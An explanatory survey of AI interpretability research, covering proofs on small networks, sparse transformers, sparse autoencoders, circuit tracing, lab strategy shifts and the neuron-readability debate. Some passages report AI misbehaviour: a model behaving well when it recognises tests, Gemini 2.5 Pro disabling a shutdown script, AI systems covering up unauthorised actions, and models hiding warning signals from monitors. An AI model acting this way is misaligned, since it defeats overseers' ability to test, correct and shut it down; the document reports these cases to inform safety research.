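A proof here is a calculation on the network's weights that yields a guaranteed minimum accuracy, together with a mathematical argument that the true accuracy can't be lower. Its length is the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. Wherever the explanation does not cover some part of the network, Gross and colleagues assume that this part behaves in the most harmful way possible. They tried 102 versions, including these three:

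| Proof | Use of the explanation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None; runs every input | About 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | Splits the network into its separate paths, then checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Also uses the fact that attention depends on size, and treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | About 2 million | 70.2% |

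Shorter proofs generally guarantee less, much as smaller tree copies are generally less faithful to the model, but a proof is still correct however short it is. Some of the shortest proofs guaranteed almost nothing. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely, so Gross and colleagues suggest using the strength of the guarantee to grade explanations.

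The main obstacle was small errors. The explanation describes each part of the network only approximately, and the leftover errors look like noise. Suppose there are 100 of them, each of size 0.1. If their signs are random, they mostly cancel and add up to about 1. But a proof can't assume that they cancel, so it has to allow for the case where they all have the same sign and add up to 10. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices behind the attention step one by one, this worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the guarantee became worthless. They could avoid this only by multiplying the matrices out in full, the long calculation that the explanation was supposed to replace. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the noise in a network cancels. If so, a person could understand every pattern in the network and still be unable to guarantee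 much about it.

Other researchers have extended the method a little. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used it to explain the neuron layer in Pizza networks. They found that each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and together these areas approximate an integral whose exact value is the wave the network needs. This let them put an upper limit on the layer's error without trying all the inputs. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) did similar work for networks that combine permutations. According to *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), the bottleneck for larger models is that people have had to write these proofs by hand.

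All of these proofs also need an exact statement of the right answer. "The largest of four numbers" is easy to define, but nobody can write a formula that defines which photographs show a horse.

Strict standards are hard to meet even when the task is well defined. *AlgZoo* is a collection of tiny networks from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues. Some of these networks find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. For one with 10 weights, ARC's researchers could derive the error rate, about 1 in 13,000, from the weights alone. They believe they more or less fully understand one with 32 weights. They have failed with one that has 432 weights. They can describe what several of its 16 neurons do, but they can't use this to estimate its accuracy as well as they could by testing it on random inputs with the same amount of computing.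 The modular-addition network has about 500 times as many weights as this one, so regularity seems to matter more than size.

### Training networks to be readable

Most networks have no such regular structure, but engineers can train for one. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes transformers trained this way at OpenAI to predict Python code. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights and set the others to zero. In the sparsest networks, about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had only a few connections.

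They then wrote 20 small tasks, each with two possible continuations, such as closing a quotation with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit, a set of connected units, that could still do the task when all other units were frozen at their average activation. The circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary "dense" networks that predict code equally well.

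The circuit for quotation marks has 12 units and nine connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention step uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the text, where it determines the answer.

The circuit for nested lists has to choose between one closing bracket and two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Gao and colleagues predicted from this explanation that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. It did, both in this network and in dense networks of similar ability.

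Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense ones of the same ability, both to train and to run. For a network of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits simpler but the predictions worse. Larger networks with the same number of nonzero weights have simpler circuits and predict better, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect to train or fully explain a leading model this way. The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still reports the same size limit and says sparse networks need substantially more computing to train.

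Using sparse networks to explain existing models would take less compute. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse network alongside a dense one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense network became much more likely to choose the other mark. They tried this on only two tasks, and the effect was weaker on the second. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) takes a related approach, splitting a network's weights into sparse parts.

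The most serious criticism is that the search for circuits may find ones that don't reflect how the full network works. A 2026 replication, *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained sparse networks on simple stories and confirmed that they usually have smaller circuits. But the search also found a circuit for a nonsense task, in which the next word should be "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. This circuit needed about 30 units to be right more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for choosing the right pronoun. In another case, a unit that picked out questions in the circuit did not do so in the full network. The search had also used only sentences with a man and a woman. When a sentence mentioned two people of the same gender, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, while many of the circuits gave it almost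 none.

So a small, readable circuit that does the task may not be what the network uses. The replication switched units off instead of freezing them at their average, which may have made the problem worse. Its author attributes the problem to the search, not the sparse training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits.

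The search has another limit for anyone looking for biases, because it starts from a task with a known right answer. The network learned from ordinary code, without a formula for what it should do, but somebody had to think of quotation marks before the program could find their circuit. Gao and colleagues hope that people will eventually be able to read circuits directly from the connections. They are optimistic about the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 connections in total. The main components of the nested-list circuit have 283, and minor units that they left out of their description add another 1,217. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without knowing the task.

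## Feature dictionaries and circuit graphs in large language models

Gao and colleagues trained new networks because the neurons of ordinary language models are hard to interpret. Many neurons are "polysemantic", meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. In the best-known example, from an image model, a single neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, so knowing that it is active isn't enough to tell which one the picture shows.

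### More features than neurons

The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons. A language model has too few neurons to have a separate one for every name, topic and grammatical pattern. According to the hypothesis, it represents each feature as a direction in the space of activations, so each feature involves many neurons and each neuron takes part in many features.

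Suppose a layer has only two neurons, whose activations can be negative, but represents three features. Each feature has its own direction:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French text | 1 | 0 |
| Computer code | −0.6 | 0.8 |
| Legal language | −0.6 | −0.8 |

A passage of code with strength 5 produces the activations (−3, 4). The first neuron alone doesn't distinguish code from legal language, since both make its activation negative, but the two neurons together do.

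This fails when too many features are present at once. French text and code, each with strength 5, produce (2, 4), but French text with strength 11, code with strength 10 and legal language with strength 5 also produce (2, 4). Two numbers can't determine three strengths unless we assume that most strengths are zero. This is reasonable for language, because any one sentence is about very few of the things a model can represent.

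In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023), who worked on superposition at Anthropic, presented resolving it as the foundation for more ambitious goals, including methods that work on large models. The superposition hypothesis is still disputed. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that neurons don't need untangling.

### Untangling activations with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to explain. It has two parts. The encoder turns the activations $x$ into a longer list of feature strengths $f$, and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from that list:

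$$f = \max(0,\; W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, and together the columns form a feature dictionary. Training adjusts both parts to make the following loss as small as possible:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the squared difference between the real and the rebuilt activations. The second term penalises the use of features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of activations with only a few features. $\lambda$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term.

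For the two-neuron layer, let the encoder use the same three directions as the decoder, set both constants to zero and let $\lambda$ be 0.1. Feature strengths are in the order French, code, legal:

| | Code only | French and code |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | (−3, 4) | (2, 4) |
| Encoder totals | −3, 5, −1.4 | 2, 2, −4.4 |
| Feature strengths | 0, 5, 0 | 2, 2, 0 |
| Rebuilt activations | (−3, 4) | (0.8, 1.6) |
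| Squared difference | 0 | 7.2 |
| Loss | 0.5 | 7.6 |

The autoencoder handles the code perfectly. For the mixed passage, it picks the right two features but gives them a strength of 2 instead of 5. The remainder, (1.2, 2.4), doesn't belong to any feature. Better weights could shrink this remainder, but in real models some is always left.

This example started from known features. With a real model, nobody knows the features beforehand, so training has to find their directions. Researchers or another language model then look at the texts that activate each unnamed feature most strongly and give it a label such as "Texas".

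It is unclear how many of these features are the model's own. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones at a single layer usually made a language model's predictions as bad as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was a rough extrapolation, and the dictionaries were early ones. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested dictionaries on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs rebuilt the activations fairly well, accounting for about 71% of their variation, but found only 7% to 9% of the true features.

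### Tracing how a model produces one answer

A dictionary lists what a model represents at some point in its computation, but not how the model gets from one feature to the next. Anthropic developed circuit tracing to show those steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced the autoencoder with a similar network called a transcoder. An autoencoder reconstructs its own input, while a transcoder takes the input to a layer of neurons and predicts that layer's output, so it can replace the neurons. In the paper's version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer of neurons and every later one, which makes the circuits simpler.

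Researchers trained transcoders for a small language model with 18 layers and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoders had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku. Replacing all the neurons with these features, while leaving the attention steps unchanged, gives a "replacement model".

The best replacement for the 18-layer model chose the same next word fragment as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. This figure can't be compared with the 97% that some tree copies reached, because a language model chooses among thousands of fragments rather than a few classes. Ameisen and colleagues also made the test harder by leaving out prompts on which the original was very confident. Still, a replacement that gives a different answer so often can't explain the whole model.

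For this reason, they build a separate "local" replacement for each prompt they study. They run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns, and hold them fixed in the replacement. At every layer, they also add back whatever the features failed to reproduce, so the local replacement gives exactly the same output as the original.

The added remainders appear in the graph as "error" nodes. In the two-neuron example, the error node for the mixed passage would hold the values (1.2, 2.4). An error node stands for a part of the computation that no feature describes. It can affect later features and the final answer, but it has no incoming connections, so the graph doesn't show what produced it.

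The other nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the candidate answers. The strength of a connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ is the weight between the two. To invent some numbers, if a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and its weight to an "Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 1.5. A feature's incoming contributions add up to the total that determines whether, and how strongly, it becomes active. This is possible because fixing the attention leaves only simple sums between one feature and the next.

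Around a hundred features are active for each word fragment, and the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. A program therefore removes the less influential nodes. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. It often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections. The diagrams that Anthropic publishes are simpler because researchers have grouped similar features.

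### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a companion paper led by Jack Lindsey, applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first, or it could have learned that "Dallas" and "capital" go with "Austin".

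In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, and the word "capital" activates features that favour naming a capital city. The Texas and capital features together activate features that favour the word "Austin". The Dallas features also activate the Austin features directly, so the model seems to use a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey's team tested this on the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and added California features from a similar prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin could not produce that answer, so the state features help determine which capital the model names.

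The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from this quarter. They say the graphs capture only a small part of what the model does even in these published cases.

### From one graph to the whole model

A program that drew such a graph for every prompt might still not explain the whole model, partly because each graph is a local explanation. The graph for Dallas doesn't show whether the model uses the same steps for a small town, or what it does when a city's name occurs in several states. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve at one point and becomes less accurate away from that point.

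The exact match on the one prompt is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers forced it by adding the errors back in. The replacement model may reach the same output by a different mechanism. To check this, the researchers changed features in the original model and compared the effects with those the graph predicted. The effects generally matched qualitatively, with some deviations.

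The graph leaves out some of the computation. Because the method holds attention fixed, the graph shows which information the model moved from one word to another, but not why. For example, the 18-layer model correctly completed the abbreviation of the invented "National Digital Analytics Group" after being given the N, yet the word "National" had hardly any influence on the result in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" mainly affected which words the attention steps drew information from.

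Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications, and an auditor looking for bias draws the circuit graph for one refusal. A strong "postcode" feature would give the auditor a lead. Even if the graph has no such feature, the postcode may still have affected the decision through an error node or attention.

Reading the weights between features would be a more direct route to a global explanation, because these weights are the same for every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues also tried this, but ran into interference. In the two-neuron layer, the directions for French text and code overlap, so anything later in the network that reads "French" also picks up a bit of "code". Most features overlap to some degree, so the useful connections are hard to pick out from the many accidental ones. The approach did help explain how the model adds small numbers, a task almost as regular as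 modular addition.

Even if every label were right, thirty million features would be too many for anyone to read. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. Rao's theorem only partly supports this, because a large model might still compute something simple, though nothing so far suggests that language models do.

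The people who build these tools are fairly open about their limits. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which made the method available for other companies' open models, describes the graphs as "partially" revealing a model's steps. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, discussing follow-up work by several laboratories, compare the study of AI models to biology because nobody designed the mechanisms of either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the field's methods still need conceptual and practical improvements.

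### DeepMind turns to practical tasks

Neel Nanda, the first author of the modular-addition study, leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. The team then tested whether the dictionaries helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts, including kinds that were not in the training data.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) compared detectors built from a few readable sparse autoencoder features with linear probes. A linear probe, which is about the simplest detector possible, flags an input when a weighted sum of the activations is high enough. The autoencoder detectors did worse than the probes, although the team had expected them to cope better with unfamiliar prompts. The probes also take much less compute. DeepMind then gave fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

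Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, at first found sparse autoencoders promising for identifying spurious correlations and poor-quality data, but then got similar results with simple methods that used no autoencoder. They do not rule out other uses for autoencoders.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Nanda draws a distinction that makes sense of these results: sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler methods work better when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change. An auditor who suspects a model of using postcodes would therefore do better with a probe, while one with no suspicion yet might learn something from a feature dictionary.

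On 1 December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced a wider change: the team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems with whatever method works. It did so partly because it had no good way to tell whether the old approach was succeeding. The team had spent months getting autoencoders to rebuild activations more accurately with a given number of features. Perfect accuracy would have been extremely useful, but nobody could say how useful a somewhat smaller error was. The team now chooses a "proxy task", a test on today's models that should track progress on the problem it cares about.

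They also found that the work that had been useful relied on very incomplete understanding. Their main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. The rate at which the model behaved in ways Anthropic would reject had dropped to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it did. Lindsey's team compared the model's activations on different prompts and found a direction that corresponded to being tested. When they subtracted this direction, the rate rose to about 8%. Directions from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the one found by this simple comparison.

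In some cases, the team didn't need to look inside the model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused by two conflicting instructions. Once they stated in the prompt that shutting down took priority, it always complied.

Finally, they expect that very powerful AI may arrive fairly soon, while even near-complete reverse-engineering still looks far away. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for a podcast, summarises Nanda as thinking that the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead". The team is milder in the announcement itself, where they accept that ambitious goals might work with more time and investment. They say some researchers should keep pursuing these goals, though they disagree among themselves about how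 many.

One commenter on the announcement objects that important discoveries usually come from curiosity, and that Newton or Darwin could not have planned theirs by asking what would be useful within ten years. The team accepts that this may be true of some breakthroughs. But they think researchers already do too much curiosity-driven work because they enjoy it, and that it's easy to spend months on an interesting question that leads nowhere.

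### Anthropic follows in 2026

Anthropic had been the main organization trying to explain whole models. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that he hoped people would understand the inner workings of AI models before the models became overwhelmingly powerful. Lindsey (2026) announced on 3 December, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team had "shifted substantially" over the past year. The team's main aim had been to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, by breaking them into readable parts and describing how the parts interact. The team now concentrates on research that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models work at other levels of detail.

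One reason to look inside a model is that developers may soon learn less from reading what it writes. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's. Another reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators want to know what led to a particular action, and they don't need an account of the whole model for that.

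Some of the team's newer tools are simpler. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its computation. It needs only one fixed table of weights per layer, and in their tests it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions. They describe the work as preliminary. Such a lens can show that a model represents "Texas" before it answers "Austin", but not how "Texas" leads to "Austin".

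### The case for full understanding

The goal of fully understanding how networks work still has supporters. *Reverse engineering*, an entry in a review of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of 100 to 200 people work full-time in this area. One of them is Leo Gao of OpenAI, who led the work on sparse transformers. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), he defends the goal but admits that it might be impossible.

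Gao compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing messages at a few points. Each message gives a little information, but the overall picture can be misleading. Watching the program run step by step in a debugger often reveals mistaken assumptions that the programmer didn't know about. Gao expects understanding mechanisms to help in a similar way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as that a model is well behaved or that it is only pretending to be.

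The other main argument is about future systems. If developers fix a problem without knowing why the fix works, they can't tell when it will stop working. If they understood the mechanism, they could better predict which changes to a model are likely to break the fix. This is a good reason to want understanding, but it doesn't show that researchers can get it in time.

Gao points to progress on that question. In 2022, researchers traced how a language model completes a simple kind of sentence to a circuit of over two dozen attention units, each with 64 channels. Their explanation left out the neuron layers. The sparse transformers do tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. As Gao partly concedes, this comparison makes the newer work look better than it is, because the researchers built the sparse networks to be readable instead of explaining an existing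 model. The replication that found readable circuits for a nonsense task is another reason for caution.

Gao also argues that researchers can measure progress in ambitious work. In one strict test, researchers replace a model's activations with values predicted from the written explanations of its features, and check whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests Gao knows of. Gao concludes that researchers have plenty of room to improve and should value rigour more than impressive-looking circuits. The zeros also show how far the field is from its goal. Researchers can't use these tests to compare methods that all score zero so, as Gao acknowledges, they have to use weaker tests for now.

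A commenter on Gao's post objects that full human understanding is out of reach in principle, because AI models absorb much of the detail of the world and no person can hold all of it in mind. Looking up only the part relevant to a question wouldn't solve this, since people would still have to rule out that some hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. Even strong but incomplete evidence is hard to get, because when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts often compensate and obscure the role of the missing part. The commenter also doubts that this more modest goal should still be called "ambitious", but wants the research to continue because it may carry over to very different future systems.

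Another commenter makes a point in Gao's favour. Many practical methods look for a warning signal inside a model, and developers will be tempted to train the model until the signal disappears. But this may only teach the model to hide the signal's cause. A deeper understanding could let developers correct the cause, and might be harder for the model to evade.

*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) criticizes the practical approach on different grounds. It argues that looking inside a model takes a lot of resources, and that under this approach such work has to compete with methods that treat the model as a black box and don't need those resources. Research then survives if it wins the comparison, whether or not it helps anyone understand the model. The essay's example is a newer kind of tool that describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Nobody can trace which part of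 the activations led to a given description, and the descriptions can include invented details. The essay concludes that researchers should either try to understand the model or try to get the best results, and not expect one kind of work to do both.

DeepMind partly answers this in its announcement by saying that a task can test understanding itself. For example, one group can train a hidden goal into a model and see whether another group finds it (a later section covers such tests). Researchers can also use an explanation to predict something new about a model and check the prediction, as Gao and colleagues did with very long lists. But these tests reward finding what somebody planted or predicted, so a method could do well on them and still leave most of the model unexplained.

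A mathematician commenting on Gao's post asks whether researchers might end up with a mechanistic explanation for every small region of the data but none for the whole model. One of Gao's own proposals is similar. It would use a sparse network to explain an existing model only on a very specific subset of its inputs, which would at least cover more than one prompt at a time.

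## Reading individual neurons: from BERT in 2021 to the dispute of 2026

Feature dictionaries became popular because most researchers had given up on reading neurons directly. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is the most natural unit of a network's computation but not of human understanding. In the autumn of 2026, several researchers came to nearly the opposite view, that the function of most neurons in current language models can be described briefly. This would make whole models easier to study, because neurons are already part of the model and nobody has to train a second network to find them.

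Researchers usually label a neuron the way they label a dictionary feature, by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. A 2021 experiment shows how this can go wrong.

### One unit with several meanings

BERT is a language model Google released in 2018. Its final output for a piece of text is a list of 768 numbers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) treated each position in this list as a neuron. They ran sentences from several collections of text through the model. For a given neuron, they picked the sentences with the highest values in each collection and had people look for patterns in them.

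Neuron 221 seemed to stand for one simple concept in one collection and a different one in another. Other neurons behaved similarly, averaging 2.5 patterns each. Bolukbasi and colleagues then repeated the exercise with random directions, which are randomly weighted sums of all 768 numbers. People found patterns in 82% of the random directions, compared with 80% of the neurons. So a clear pattern in a neuron's top sentences is hardly evidence that the neuron stands for anything.

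Part of the explanation is that BERT gives similar lists of numbers to sentences with similar meanings. A map shows why this matters. People in the northernmost villages of Italy mostly speak German. Latitude doesn't measure how German a place is, since many people in the northernmost villages of Finland speak Sámi, but someone who had only a list of Italian villages might conclude that it does. Going north-west instead, they would find that the far corner of Italy is partly French-speaking. Whichever direction we choose, the most extreme places tend to be close together and so to have things in common.

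The other part is that every collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, so a different group of similar sentences ends up at the extreme in each. A description based on one slice can be accurate for that slice and wrong elsewhere. For example, an auditor who studies a bank's model only on applications from Vienna might conclude that a neuron responds to students. Across the whole country, the same neuron might respond to short rental contracts, which in the Viennese applications happened to belong to students. More applications from Vienna would make the auditor more confident without correcting the mistake.

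Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that attributions, sparse autoencoders and other methods can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test each finding against explicit alternatives, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with random directions.

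### What counts as a neuron, and what a pole is

The neurons in the 2026 dispute are a different kind of unit from those in the BERT experiment. For each word fragment, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, and every attention step and every layer of neurons adds to it. BERT's 768 numbers are the final values in this list, so each of them mixes contributions from the whole network.

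A neuron in the usual sense is inside one of the layers. It takes in the running total $x$, computes a single number and uses it to add something back. In many current language models, the calculation is

$$h = \text{SiLU}(g \cdot x)\,(u \cdot x), \qquad \text{SiLU}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $g$ and $u$ are lists of weights that the model learned in training and $h$ is the activation. The neuron then adds $h\,w$ to the running total, where $w$ is a third learned list. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative ones into nearly zero, so the first factor works like a gate. If $g \cdot x$ is 3 and $u \cdot x$ is −2, the gate is open and the activation is about −5.7. If $g \cdot x$ is −5 instead, the activation is close to zero.

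Unlike the neuron in the invented loan model, this one can have a negative activation, and then it adds the opposite of $w$. The texts that make it strongly positive may be unrelated to those that make it strongly negative. Researchers therefore describe the two signs separately and call each one a pole.

There is reason to expect these neurons to be more readable than BERT's output numbers. The gate works on each neuron separately, which makes single neurons more likely to develop a meaning of their own. Nothing comparable happens to the individual positions in the running total. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the running total, where the need for compression is much greater, but not in the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition in both would make the features interfere with each other too much.

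### The cat-and-car neuron again

The neuron that responded to both cat faces and car fronts comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made it the standard example of a neuron that responds to unrelated things in *Zoom In*. In 2026, Cammarata, by then at the interpretability company Goodfire, concluded that they had misread it.

They had relied partly on a program that generates an image to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, whiskers and fur appeared in these images whether or not they were needed to activate the neuron, because InceptionV1 had learned from many photographs of cats and dogs. Cammarata made the program stay closer to the way real photographs activate the network, and also looked at the negative pole. The neuron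 turned out to respond to sharp V shapes, which are found in flames, fox faces and the jets of water from a fireboat as well as in cats and cars. Round things, such as balls and wheels, made its activation negative.

The original evidence for superposition has also been disputed. *Zoom In* described a car feature whose signal seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons, apparently to save space. According to Leiphone, these neurons instead respond to left-right symmetrical objects facing the camera, which can be cars or dogs. Cammarata adds that nothing later in the network recovers the car signal supposedly stored there, and knows of no second published circuit of this kind.

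Superposition predicts that a network with too few neurons will pack unrelated things into the same ones. Reinterpreting two examples doesn't test this, so Cammarata cut one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and trained the network again. The ten neurons came to respond to broader categories, not to unrelated things. For example, one responded to curves and loops in general, where the original network had separate neurons for curves at different angles. Likewise, over a 300-fold range of network sizes, a small network might have one neuron for cars where a large one had several for different kinds of car.

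InceptionV1's last layer had still looked jumbled, which Cammarata attributes to the model's old design. With newer design features but the same training data and size, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

Cammarata calls the underlying process "recursive generalization". A neuron first responds to one thing, then also to things related to it, and then to things related to those. In a language model, one neuron first responded to the letter sequence "iy", then to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain that sequence. Leiphone gives a longer chain for an image neuron, from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow things, round things and dogs in flower fields, and eventually to broccoli.

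One worry is that an imaginative person can connect almost any two things by such a chain. Cammarata's best reply is to watch neurons during training, when the offshoots appear one after another. A description also has to let us predict what else will activate the neuron, and "sharp V shapes" does this better than "cats and cars".

### How many neurons remain unexplained

For Qwen3-32B, an open language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, Cammarata gives a rough estimate of how many poles have a clear job. The model has 64 layers with 25,600 neurons each. That makes 1,638,400 neurons and twice as many poles, so the percentages correspond to these numbers:

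| Poles | Share | Number in Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| One main job, often with small offshoots | about 90% | about 2.9 million |
| Two related jobs | about 7% | about 230,000 |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% | about 66,000 to 131,000 |

The estimate comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata warns against taking it too literally. It depends on how far down the list of activations one looks, since one neuron's strongest activations are about the Titanic, while its weaker ones include other voyages and steam engines. It also depends on what counts as one job. An automatic tool assigned unrelated jobs to the Titanic neuron, but in many of those cases the next word was "boat", and the tool had used only the preceding words. Cammarata didn't think a single score was important but included one because early readers wanted a number.

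In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7% of the neurons in an older model, even by its most generous measure. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models, the tools and the standard for a good explanation all changed. The change in tools matters a lot, because the newer work uses AI agents that propose a description, examine the neuron's connections and look for counterexamples.

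DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) reports a test of such descriptions on 200 randomly chosen neurons. From each description, an agent wrote new texts that should activate the neuron and others with a similar meaning that should not. Among the descriptions that could be scored, 76% of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11% of the others. This is good evidence that the descriptions capture something real, since a pattern that existed only in the original texts would not appear in new ones. Still, about a quarter of the texts meant to activate the neuron failed to do so strongly.

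### What the 92%, 95% and 73% measure

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, contains more systematic tests. These used another Qwen model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a "mixture of experts", in which each layer's neurons form many groups, called experts, and a router chooses a few experts for each word fragment.

The chosen experts in each layer have a total of 4,096 neurons. Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 with the strongest activations and set the other 92.2% to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. A language model's loss is lower when it gives a higher probability to the word fragment that comes next in the text. If the loss started at 2.00, for example, this rise would lower the typical probability of the right fragment from 13.5% to 12.8%.

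So at any given moment, most of the active experts' neurons make little difference. The strongest 320 change from one word fragment to the next, so this doesn't mean that the model could do without 92% of the neurons. But it suggests that researchers interpreting the model can mostly ignore weak activations, which are the hardest to describe. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their effect in the top 3% and the bottom 3% of their range.

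The 95% is how accurately another language model, given only a neuron's description, could tell whether the neuron would fire (become strongly active) in a passage. This test was fairly easy because the comparison passages were random. If a neuron responds only to Colorado, the wrong description "US states" would do almost as well as the right one, because very few random passages mention any US state. The near misses in the test of 200 neurons are better at catching such mistakes.

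To get the 73% figure, Tigges and colleagues switched off a neuron and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Then they put back activations that a language model had predicted from the description for each word fragment. If switching off the neuron does 10 units of damage and even an ideal simulation could repair only 8 of them, a score of 73% means that the description repaired 5.8. This test is harder because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron fires, not just whether it fires. But the score covers only the neuron's high activations, and the rest of the model keeps working normally. In the strict tests that Leo Gao described, written explanations have to replace far more of the model's activations, and every existing method scores zero.

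Tigges and colleagues grouped a neuron's firings into "modes" according to which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect, but some were polysemantic, meaning they had more than one meaning. One neuron for Colorado has a rare second mode for tornadoes. A rare mode hardly changes an average score, but it could be the one that matters to someone looking for a bias.

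### Reading what a neuron adds

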